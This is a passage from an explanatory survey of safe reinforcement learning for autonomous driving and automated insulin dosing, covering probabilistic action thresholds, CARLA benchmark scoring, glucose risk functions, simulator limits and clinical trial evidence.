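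Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, set an explicit limit on the risk instead. Their simulated car had to turn left across the path of another car and a pedestrian. The researchers wrote rules for how everyone moves, divided positions and speeds into a grid, and calculated, for each possible action, the highest achievable probability of then finishing the turn without a collision. The learning controller could choose only actions for which this probability exceeded 0.9999. If no action qualified, it braked hard. The table gives the results of 10,000 simulated turns with both a car and a pedestrian.

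| Policy | Turns with a collision | Average time steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42 |
| Reinforcement learning with a collision penalty | 0.96% | 22 |
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0.00% | 87 |
| Reinforcement learning among permitted actions | 0.00% | 28 |

Even the random policy had no collisions, so the safety came from the calculation, not from learning. Learning made the car about three times faster. Penalties alone did not achieve this. With a collision penalty of 5, the car did not move, and 1.5 was the safest penalty that still gave a useful policy.

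### No collisions in 10,000 turns

If the true collision rate were 0.01%, which appears to be the most the threshold allows, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no collisions in 10,000 turns. With no collisions in 10,000 turns, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 0.01%, the experimenters would have needed about 30,000 turns without a collision. Bouton and colleagues say that more simulations might produce collisions.

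The threshold also applies to only one action at a time, and each calculation assumes that the car will drive as safely as possible afterwards. But the learned policy may take another small risk at the next step. In the worst case, a turn of 28 steps could reach the threshold 28 times, for a total risk of almost 0.3%. The simulations suggest that the policy didn't do this, but the threshold alone doesn't prevent it. For the scenario in the table, the program also calculated the risks from the other car and the pedestrian separately, so an action could pass both checks even if the best way to avoid one led towards the other.

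Even a success rate close to 1 per turn can be unacceptable for a fleet, because a fleet makes so many turns. If 1,000 cars each make ten such turns a day, a success rate of 0.9999 per turn would result in an average of one collision a day.

All these figures come from simulated traffic. The pedestrian walks at about 1 metre per second with random changes, the other car follows simple rules, and the program has exact information about where each is going. Bouton and colleagues say that the model has to be conservative for the result to hold on a real road. If real pedestrians sometimes run, the calculation does not account for it, and running more simulations would not reveal the omission.

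Neither experiment tests whether a controller chooses the correct lane, because the controllers can't steer. They decide only when to go and how hard to accelerate or brake along a path that the engineers placed on the correct side of the road.

The second method could express a lane rule, though. Bouton and colleagues write their requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen over time. In it, G means "at every moment", and the lorry rule becomes

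G( over_line → blocked ∧ permitted ∧ clear )

The car may be over the line only when its lane is blocked, the markings permit crossing, and the oncoming lane is clear. A program can check this formula in every predicted state, but only if the state already has labels for all four conditions, and assigning those labels is most of the difficulty. If a vehicle is wrongly labeled double-parked, the crossing that Zoox wanted to prevent would satisfy the formula.

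### Learning to drive inside a learned model

The controllers in both experiments used traffic models that engineers had largely written by hand. *Think2Drive* (2024), by Qifeng Li, Xiaosong Jia and colleagues, instead trains a driving policy in rollouts from a learned world model. It uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator whose second version added 39 kinds of difficult situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

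The simulator gives the controller a bird's-eye map instead of camera images. The map marks roads, lane lines, vehicles, pedestrians and the planned route. The world model compresses it into a short code, as SafeDreamer's does with camera images, and the policy trains on predicted codes and rewards, which is much faster than running the simulator. The policy reached what its developers call expert-level driving after three days of training on a single graphics processor.

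The reward at each step combines four terms:

r = r_speed + α₁ r_travel + α₂ r_deviation + α₃ r_steer

The first term rewards a suitable speed, and the second rewards progress along the route. The third is a penalty that grows with distance from the centre of the lane, and the fourth discourages sudden changes of steering. The weights α set the terms' relative importance. Only the third term concerns lanes, and it can favour the legal side only because the route CARLA gives the car runs along that side. The world model learns to predict this penalty like any other number. If the engineers mirrored the map and the route, the same algorithm would learn to drive on the left.

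The deviation term acts as a fixed penalty for passing the parked lorry. In the example, the car has to drive about 2.8 metres from the centre of its lane for five seconds, and it will do so if the progress it gains is worth more than the penalty. The same trade-off applies to driving past a queue. The policy may still learn to treat the two manoeuvres differently because of what tends to follow, such as meeting an oncoming car at the head of the queue. It would then be avoiding only the danger, and might still pass a queue illegally where there was none.

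A real car has no such map of its surroundings. *Raw2Drive* (2025), by Zhenjie Yang, Xiaosong Jia and colleagues, keeps the approach but adds a second world model that works from the car's sensors. The developers first train a world model and a policy on the simulator's map. They then train the second model to match the first, so that both produce similar codes and predictions for the same drive. Finally, they use the first model's reward predictions to help train a policy that uses only the sensors.

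Both systems have results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes that each contain one difficult situation. The controller with the map completed about 85% of the routes within the time limit and without an infraction, while the controller with sensors completed about 50%. They differ in more than their inputs, but most of the gap probably comes from perception. Knowing the exact traffic, lanes and route helps a lot, and for following a lane rule it may help more than an accurate forecast.

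These experiments don't show that a learned model prevents accidents during training, either. The world model needs examples of crashes to predict them, and both systems gathered those examples by crashing in the CARLA simulator. Simulated crashes do no damage, so the benefit of the learned model is speed. SMBPO was meant for settings where each crash does serious damage.

### How CARLA scores the wrong lane

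CARLA's public leaderboard multiplies the percentage of the route a car completes by a factor for each infraction. These are the main factors in version 2.0.

| Infraction | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting a stationary object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |
| Driving outside the route's lanes for a share x of the route | 1 − x |

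On a route of one kilometre, a car that spends 40 metres in the oncoming lane keeps 96% of its score. If it hits another vehicle, it keeps 60%. It would have to drive 400 metres on the wrong side to lose as much as in one crash. It is reasonable to penalise a crash more than a single short crossing, but a car that makes such a crossing on every route still averages 96%, so a high average doesn't show that it keeps to its side.

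The score also penalizes excessive caution. A car that stops behind a lorry halfway along the route and never passes it scores 50, while one that hits the lorry and then finishes the route scores 60. A benchmark needs some penalty for getting stuck, since otherwise a parked car would get the best score, but this benchmark lets a developer gain points by making the policy drive more boldly around obstacles. NHTSA suspects that Avride's cars drive too boldly in the same kind of situation.

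Some of CARLA's scenarios include the lorry problem. A parked vehicle, a crash or roadworks blocks the lane, and the car has to use the oncoming lane to get past. In these scenarios, CARLA's code stops checking for wrong-lane driving until the car has passed. The scenario's designers can set this exception by hand at that point on the route because they know the obstacle justifies crossing, but a car on a public road has to judge that for itself.

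### What traffic data reveal about the law

A model that predicts traffic well will have learned a good deal about which side of the road is legal. Nearly every car in British recordings keeps left, so a model that didn't reflect this would make bad predictions. A program could use these recordings to work out the usual direction of each lane without reading a sign. A model trained on them would be badly wrong in France, and the models in an ensemble trained only on British roads might not disagree enough to reveal the error.

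A controller can predict where drivers usually go and still drive elsewhere. Suppose the only penalty is for collisions, and one option is to cut a corner through the oncoming lane of an empty road. A perfect model correctly predicts that the car will get round safely, so the controller cuts the corner. To prevent this, it would need a separate penalty for driving where other cars do not. That penalty would also discourage it from passing the lorry, since most recorded cars on any given stretch of road stay in their lane.

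Drivers' habits can also differ from the law. If most drivers exceed the limit outside a school, an accurate traffic model will predict speeding, and a policy that imitates those drivers will speed. When a new sign makes a street one-way, recordings made before the change still show cars going both ways. Cars seldom meet a stopped school bus, so a model can predict nearly all traffic correctly without having learned the rule about buses.

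The driver behind the lorry needs prediction mainly to judge whether the oncoming lane will stay clear, since a mistake can cause a head-on crash. Whether the car may use that lane at all depends on the map, the markings and a written rule. If the system lacks that rule, a more accurate model only helps the car avoid collisions while breaking it.

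## Blood glucose and insulin dosing

A program can recognise unsafe blood glucose by comparing a single reading with a limit. Predicting the next few hours of readings is much harder, because they depend on food and insulin that no sensor can measure.

Insulin is the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system damages the cells that make it, so people with the disease have to take insulin for life. They need a steady background supply (the *basal* dose) and an extra dose for each meal (a *bolus*). *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* puts the number of people with type 1 diabetes at about 9.5 million in 2025.

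An automated insulin-dosing system has a sensor, a pump and a control program. Every few minutes, the sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells just under the skin, the program chooses an insulin dose, and the pump delivers it under the skin. In most studies, the sensor's reading trails blood glucose by 4 to 10 minutes, according to *Diabetes Technology*, a review by Kovatchev (2012).

The usual target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or 3.9 to 10 millimoles per litre. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) gives the clinical targets as more than 70% of the time in this range (60% for people under 25) and less than 4% below it.

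High glucose does most of its harm over years, by damaging blood vessels, while low glucose can cause confusion, unconsciousness and death soon after a single wrong dose. Lowering glucose to reduce the first risk can increase the second. Kovatchev describes a large trial in which intensive insulin treatment reduced the long-term complications of type 1 diabetes but increased the risk of severe low glucose. The known risk factors predicted only about 8% of those severe episodes.

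### Limits on both sides

Thomas and colleagues named only blood glucose spikes as the outcome to avoid. If a controller is penalized only for readings above 180 mg/dL, its best policy is to give as much insulin as the pump allows, because it receives no penalty even if the patient's glucose falls to 30 mg/dL and the patient loses consciousness. The engineer's list of unsafe states therefore needs a lower glucose limit as well as an upper one.

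A *risk function* goes further and gives every reading a score. Kovatchev presents a standard one for a glucose reading G in mg/dL:

r(G) = 10 × [ 1.509 × ( (ln G)^1.084 − 5.381 ) ]²

The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale, where a fall of 20 mg/dL matters much more than it does at the high end. Reinforcement learning studies often use a different function, by Magni and colleagues, which Emerson and colleagues give as

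r(G) = 10 × [ 3.5506 × ( (ln G)^0.8353 − 3.7932 ) ]²

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Standard risk | Magni risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 22.5 | 56 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 25 |
| 112.5 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 140 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 18 |

With the standard function, an hour at 50 is about as bad as an hour at 250. With Magni's, an hour at 50 is as bad as three hours at 250, so a controller trained on that function will accept more high glucose to avoid lows.

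The risk function also compensates for discounting. At a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, an event a day away counts for about 6% of its present value, and complications that take years to develop count for almost nothing. The risk function accounts for these complications by penalizing high readings when they occur.

An average of these scores can still look good despite frequent lows if glucose is rarely high. *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* therefore splits the standard function at 112.5 mg/dL into a low-glucose index and a high-glucose index. An engineer could set a limit on the first and have the controller minimise the second, which would make the task a constrained Markov decision process.

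### Four hours of insulin

Insulin acts slowly when a pump delivers it under the skin. Its effect peaks about an hour after the dose, according to *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Emerson and colleagues treat a dose as active for four hours.

The delay before insulin takes full effect makes it easy to give too much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee et al., 2020) includes experiments on a virtual adult whose glucose falls by about 36 mg/dL for each unit of insulin. If this adult's reading is 250 mg/dL and the target is 144, a controller would give 3.0 units. If the reading has only dropped to 240 half an hour later, a controller that uses only the current reading would give another 2.7 units. Together the two doses would lower glucose by about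 202 mg/dL, from 250 to 48.

The controller mistakenly gave a second dose of insulin while the glucose reading was still 240. The pump cannot remove insulin, so from that dose onwards the patient's state was irrecoverable by the pump alone. The patient could still prevent low blood glucose by eating something sweet, if they were awake and noticed in time.

A simple forecast prevents this error. Emerson and colleagues keep a running total of the insulin still to act, assuming that each dose declines in a straight line to zero over four hours. Half an hour after the first dose, seven-eighths of it, or 2.6 units, is still to act, which is enough to lower blood glucose from 240 to about 147. Accounting for this insulin reduces the second dose from 2.7 units to 0.1.

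If the controller acts every five minutes, four hours is 48 steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the SMBPO formula requires a penalty of

C > 1/0.99⁴⁸ − 1 ≈ 0.62

This equals a single penalty of about 62 at the moment of the violation, which a neural network can easily represent. Making a model that stays accurate over 48 steps is harder, because each prediction feeds the next. SMBPO's ten-step rollouts would cover 50 minutes and end before the insulin peaked.

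Exercise is one source of error because it makes the body more sensitive to insulin. If a six-unit dose normally lowers this adult's glucose by 214 mg/dL, and a walk after dinner increases the effect by a fifth, the dose lowers it by 257 mg/dL. If the model predicted a final glucose of 100 mg/dL, the actual level would be 57 mg/dL.

Meals are a larger source of prediction error. One unit of insulin covers about 10 grams of carbohydrate for this adult, so eating 60 grams without insulin would raise glucose by about 216 mg/dL. Even a perfect model of the body would not predict the meal, because the patient decides when to eat.

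The SMBPO proof is also a poor fit for glucose control because it assumes that violations are permanent and avoidable, while a reading of 181 after lunch is temporary and hard to prevent. In the experiments by Fox and colleagues, even a controller with access to the complete state of the simulated body left patients above 180 21% of the time. The proof could apply only to more extreme limits, and a risk function would have to handle the readings between them.

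### The UVA/Padova simulator

Most of this research uses a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, a set of equations that track glucose as it enters the blood from the gut and liver, and insulin as it travels from the skin to the tissues. The state consists of 13 numbers, and each virtual patient has different settings for parameters such as insulin sensitivity. The simulator also simulates sensor and pump errors. The full version has 300 virtual patients, divided equally among children, adolescents and adults, while the open-source version has 30.

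*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* recounts that in 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of control programs. Developers can therefore skip one stage of testing, but this does not mean that success in the simulator is enough for the FDA to consider a program safe for patients.

The simulator's developers have corrected it more than once. The 2008 version underestimated lows, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. The 2013 version changed how insulin acts at low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises it. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in both versions the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner, a fault that a later version corrected.

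Physical activity was still missing from simulators when *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* appeared in 2022, and Emerson and colleagues say that almost no simulator includes exercise, stress or illness. A controller could pass every test in a simulator without exercise and never have to handle something as common as a walk after dinner.

### Learning by trial and error on virtual patients

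Fox and colleagues trained a controller for each of the 30 virtual patients with soft actor-critic, the model-free algorithm that SMBPO also uses. The network received the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each, because these help predict how much food and insulin have yet to take effect. Half of its output range meant "no insulin", which made random exploration less dangerous. When the researchers removed that half for one virtual child, catastrophic failures, in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, rose from 0 to 6.6% of ten-day tests.

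The reward was the negative of the Magni risk, so it was never above zero. An episode ended early if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL, so a controller could improve its total reward by killing the patient quickly. To prevent this, the experimenters subtracted 100,000 points when glucose left that range. On six of the patients, the penalty cut catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2%.

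The SMBPO formula came later but supports their choice. The Magni risk is at most about 400 within those limits, so over 48 steps the formula requires a single penalty of about 65,000.

The comparison included a PID controller, a standard engineering method that sets the insulin dose from the current gap between blood glucose and its target, the accumulated gap and the rate of change. The table shows medians over the virtual patients for everything except failures.

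| Controller | Meals announced | Risk | Time in range | Time below 70 | Ten-day tests with a catastrophic failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PID | no | 8.86 | 71.7% | 2.0% | 0.12% |
| Reinforcement learning | no | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Standard dosing formula | yes | 8.34 | 71.1% | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| PID | yes | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.2% | 0.00% |
| Reinforcement learning | yes | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
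| Reinforcement learning, full simulator state | – | 3.58 | 78.8% | 0.0% | 0.01% |

The paper's main result, a nearly 50% drop in risk from 8.34 to 4.24, applies to patients who announce every meal. Without announcements, reinforcement learning reduced risk by about a quarter compared with PID. Most of the benefit came from fewer episodes of low blood glucose, and patients spent slightly more time above 180 mg/dL.

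Announcing meals closed about three-quarters of the gap between the controller without announcements and the one that had access to the full state of the simulated body. The risk also fell when one virtual adult ate identical meals every day, at times that varied by minutes instead of hours. It dropped by 24% with reinforcement learning and 12% with PID.

A catastrophic failure in 0.07% of ten-day tests would amount to about 2.5% a year. The real rate should be much lower, because the virtual patients never ate in response to low blood glucose. But the 0.07% figure also depended on careful selection of networks. Almost half of the tests ended in catastrophic failure when the experimenters used the final network from each training run, and nearly a fifth did when they chose the network with the lowest risk on separate validation data. The rate fell to 0.07% only after they also discarded every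 network that let glucose drop below 30 in validation.

Rare failures were also easy to miss. A second set of controllers, which started from a network trained on another virtual patient, had no failures in the first 12 years of simulated testing but 20 in the full set of 9,000 ten-day tests, or about 246 years.

These controllers became less safe when they began to adapt to a new patient. They had no catastrophic failures before training on that patient, but they failed catastrophically in 0.5% of tests after 100 simulated days of training. The rate fell to 0.22% only with more than two years of data from each patient. Training from scratch took 16.5 years per patient, which is too long to do on a real person even if it were safe.

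### Learning from recorded doses

In *offline* reinforcement learning, a controller learns only from existing records, so it doesn't have to experiment on patients. Emerson and colleagues tried this on the same 30 virtual patients, with 208 days of data for each. A well-tuned PID controller had chosen the doses in those records, with some random variation.

In offline learning, the controller can overestimate the value of doses that nobody has tried. The best of the three methods, TD3-BC, limits this by rewarding the policy for staying close to the recorded doses. It raised time in range from 61.6% to 65.3%, about 53 minutes a day, and cut time below range from 0.4% to 0.2%. Some of the gain may have come from information about meals, which the PID part of the system did not use. Another method, BCQ, achieved a similar time in range but increased time below range to 1.0%.

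In this study, a model-free controller much like the one by Fox and colleagues did badly, keeping blood glucose in range 35% of the time and failing in 13.3% of tests. Emerson and colleagues evaluated the final network instead of picking the best one, because a controller that keeps adapting to a patient would never have a final selection stage. This is a reasonable way to judge such a controller.

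Offline learning depends heavily on who or what chose the recorded doses. When trained on records from a poorly tuned PID controller, TD3-BC still improved on that controller, but its time in range was 13 percentage points lower than with the best records. Gaps in the sensor data reduced time in range by about 7 points. The program had filled each gap with the target glucose value, so missing readings were identical to perfect ones in the data.

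*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a policy trained on the hospital records of 5,228 patients. On a separate hospital data set, the policy's average estimated reward was −0.63, against −1.02 for the clinicians. This comparison relies on an estimate of what would have happened if the policy had chosen the doses, so it is weaker evidence than results from letting the policy choose doses under supervision.

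### Lower risk at a higher cost

Fox and colleagues noted that their risk function does not penalize insulin use, so a controller might use too much. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used the same glucose task, among others, to test what happens when a reward omits something that matters.

Researchers trained controllers of different sizes to minimise a patient's glycaemic risk, then evaluated them by the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and emergency visits. Compared with smaller networks, larger ones lowered the risk of hypoglycaemia more but gave more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the larger networks' treatment was more expensive overall, so the extra insulin must have cost more than the visits it prevented. One visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, or 12 extra units a day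 for a year.

Pan and colleagues classify this as a misaligned reward, because improving the score made the true objective worse. The change was gradual, unlike the sudden shifts in behaviour in some of their other tasks. The "true" objective is open to dispute, though. They chose the viewpoint of a patient who cannot easily afford insulin, while a patient with good insurance would probably prefer the larger network. The result shows that a more capable controller can increase a cost that the reward does not include, but not that the controller endangered anyone. A reward that did not penalise low blood glucose would be far more dangerous.

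### Models of individual patients

A limit on expected safety cost covers the patients in the training data, but the next patient may respond very differently to insulin. In the table of virtual patients Fox and colleagues used, one extra unit of insulin lowers glucose by 26 mg/dL in the least sensitive adult and by 112 mg/dL in the most sensitive child.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight constrained learning algorithms on simulated patients who were not in the training data. Policies that had met their safety limits in training frequently broke them on the new patients. The simulations covered type 1 and type 2 diabetes in children, adolescents and adults. The policies recommended meals and meal doses, which the simulated patients could decline.

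Their remedy is a safety filter with a learned model of glucose. The model contains several patterns of glucose change, and for each new patient the program finds the weighted mixture that best matches that person's recent history. It does not retrain the policy. What the filter does depends on the current reading:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrates, such as 15 grams of sugar, without consulting the model.
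- At 80 or above, it predicts the glucose that would follow each of the policy's most likely doses, combined with each possible meal, and makes those that lead to trouble less likely.
- Between 60 and 80, the predictive check is off, and the policy acts alone.

With the filter, time in range rose by 13% to 14% for two of the stronger algorithms, and the clinical risk score fell. This is good evidence that, in the simulator, predicting an individual's response gives protection that training on other patients does not.

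The filter has two weaknesses. It switches off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where low blood sugar begins, because small prediction errors in that range made it recommend sugar repeatedly. It also makes dangerous doses less likely without ruling them out. If the policy gives a dose a 90% chance and the filter subtracts a hypothetical 5 from its score, the dose still has about a 6% chance.

Zhang and colleagues use a learned world model to plan every dose. They trained several networks on recorded data, using the last 100 minutes, six hours and 24 hours of glucose readings and insulin. At each step, the planner tries many sequences of doses inside the model, with simulated sensor and pump errors, and scores each sequence partly by the average of its worst outcomes. If four of five simulated outcomes have a penalty of 1 and the fifth has a penalty of 20, averaging all five, as SMBPO does, gives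 4.8, while averaging only the worst fifth gives 20.

In tests on ten virtual patients, this caution raised time in range by 2.8 percentage points compared with planning for the average. It also reduced time below range by 2.3 points overall and by 7.4 points for the worst-affected patients. The final controller kept patients in range 77.6% of the time and below range 3.8% of the time, which meets both clinical targets.

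But the worst-affected patients spent 11.0% of the time with blood glucose below range, more than two and a half hours a day. When 5% of sensor readings were missing at random, this rose to 37.4%, or about nine hours a day. In the run that Zhang and colleagues examined, a layer of fixed limits changed every dose the planner proposed, so much of the control came from the limits and not from the forecast. They conclude that their results do not establish clinical safety.

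Several other systems combine learning with prediction:

- G2P2C, which *GUIDE* (2026) describes, joins a glucose predictor to a planner and infers meals from recent readings and doses, so the patient need not announce them.
- *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines deep reinforcement learning with predictive control and adds a safety limiter.
- *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* trains a policy on one patient's records and checks it in a metabolic model built from the same records. If the patient never exercised during the recording, neither the policy nor the model will have learned about exercise, so the check could miss the error.

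### The pumps people already use

Most commercial systems use either PID or model predictive control, according to Emerson and colleagues. These hybrid systems adjust the background insulin automatically but rely on the user to announce meals. PID tends to give too much insulin after a meal because its basic formula reacts to the rise in glucose without accounting for how much of the last dose is still to act. Designers can add that information to the formula.

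Model predictive control already provides the foresight that Thomas and colleagues wanted. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a product that uses it, CamAPS FX, which adjusts insulin every 8 to 12 minutes. It starts from the user's weight and total daily dose, then adapts to their glucose patterns and to how long insulin acts in their body. The models in these pumps are usually simple, and Emerson and colleagues argue that this limits them, but simple models are also easier to check and correct when a mistake has to be traced. As with robot arms that avoid hitting themselves, designers can get much of the benefit of prediction without trial-and-error learning.

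Pumps can also suspend insulin when glucose is low or falling toward low, but this fallback is weaker than a robot's brakes. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, background insulin made up 30% of the daily total. At that share, an hour's suspension would withhold about 0.6 of the virtual adult's 50 daily units, leaving glucose about 22 mg/dL higher than it would otherwise have been. The pump would have to stay off for more than four hours to cancel the mistaken second dose of 2.7 units, and glucose would already have dropped too low by then.

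Suspending insulin therefore works best when the program predicts low glucose well in advance. Fifteen grams of sugar would raise the same adult's glucose by about 54 mg/dL and act much sooner than suspension, so the most effective fallback is still for the person to eat something, which requires being awake and having food available.

### Tests in people

*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a small randomised trial that is the closest comparison in people between a learned controller and an established one. Participants used a neural-network controller and a model predictive controller at different times. Time in range was 86.1% with the neural network and 87.5% with predictive control, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively. The neural network needed one-sixth of the computation, which would be useful in a small device, but there was no sign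 that it was safer. Neural networks can be trained without reinforcement learning, so the trial provides little evidence about that method.

There is more direct work on type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Insulin Recommendations and Therapy Outcomes* (2025) lists a proof-of-concept trial of reinforcement learning in these patients, published in *Nature Medicine*. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes*, a review by developers of one such system, reports that their own system learned doses by interacting with a model of the patient and outperformed standard clinical methods. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) cites a randomised trial of learning-based control of meal doses in type 2 diabetes.

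Success in type 2 diabetes would not show that a dosing method is safe in type 1, where the body cannot reduce its own insulin supply to help offset an overdose. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a program that recommends doses for adults with type 1 diabetes who inject their insulin. The program uses Bayesian statistics to update its estimates, not reinforcement learning.

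For type 1 diabetes, Fox and colleagues, Emerson and colleagues, and Kwon and colleagues tested reinforcement learning only on simulated patients. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) write in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* that problems with safety and training efficiency have kept these methods out of clinical use. Some learned controllers cause fewer episodes of low blood glucose than PID controllers in simulation, but none of this evidence shows that they are safer for people than the predictive pumps already in use.

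Showing that a learned controller reduces severe lows would take a large trial, because they are rare. If they occur once in 20 patient-years with an existing pump and a learned controller halves that rate, a trial would need about 940 patient-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
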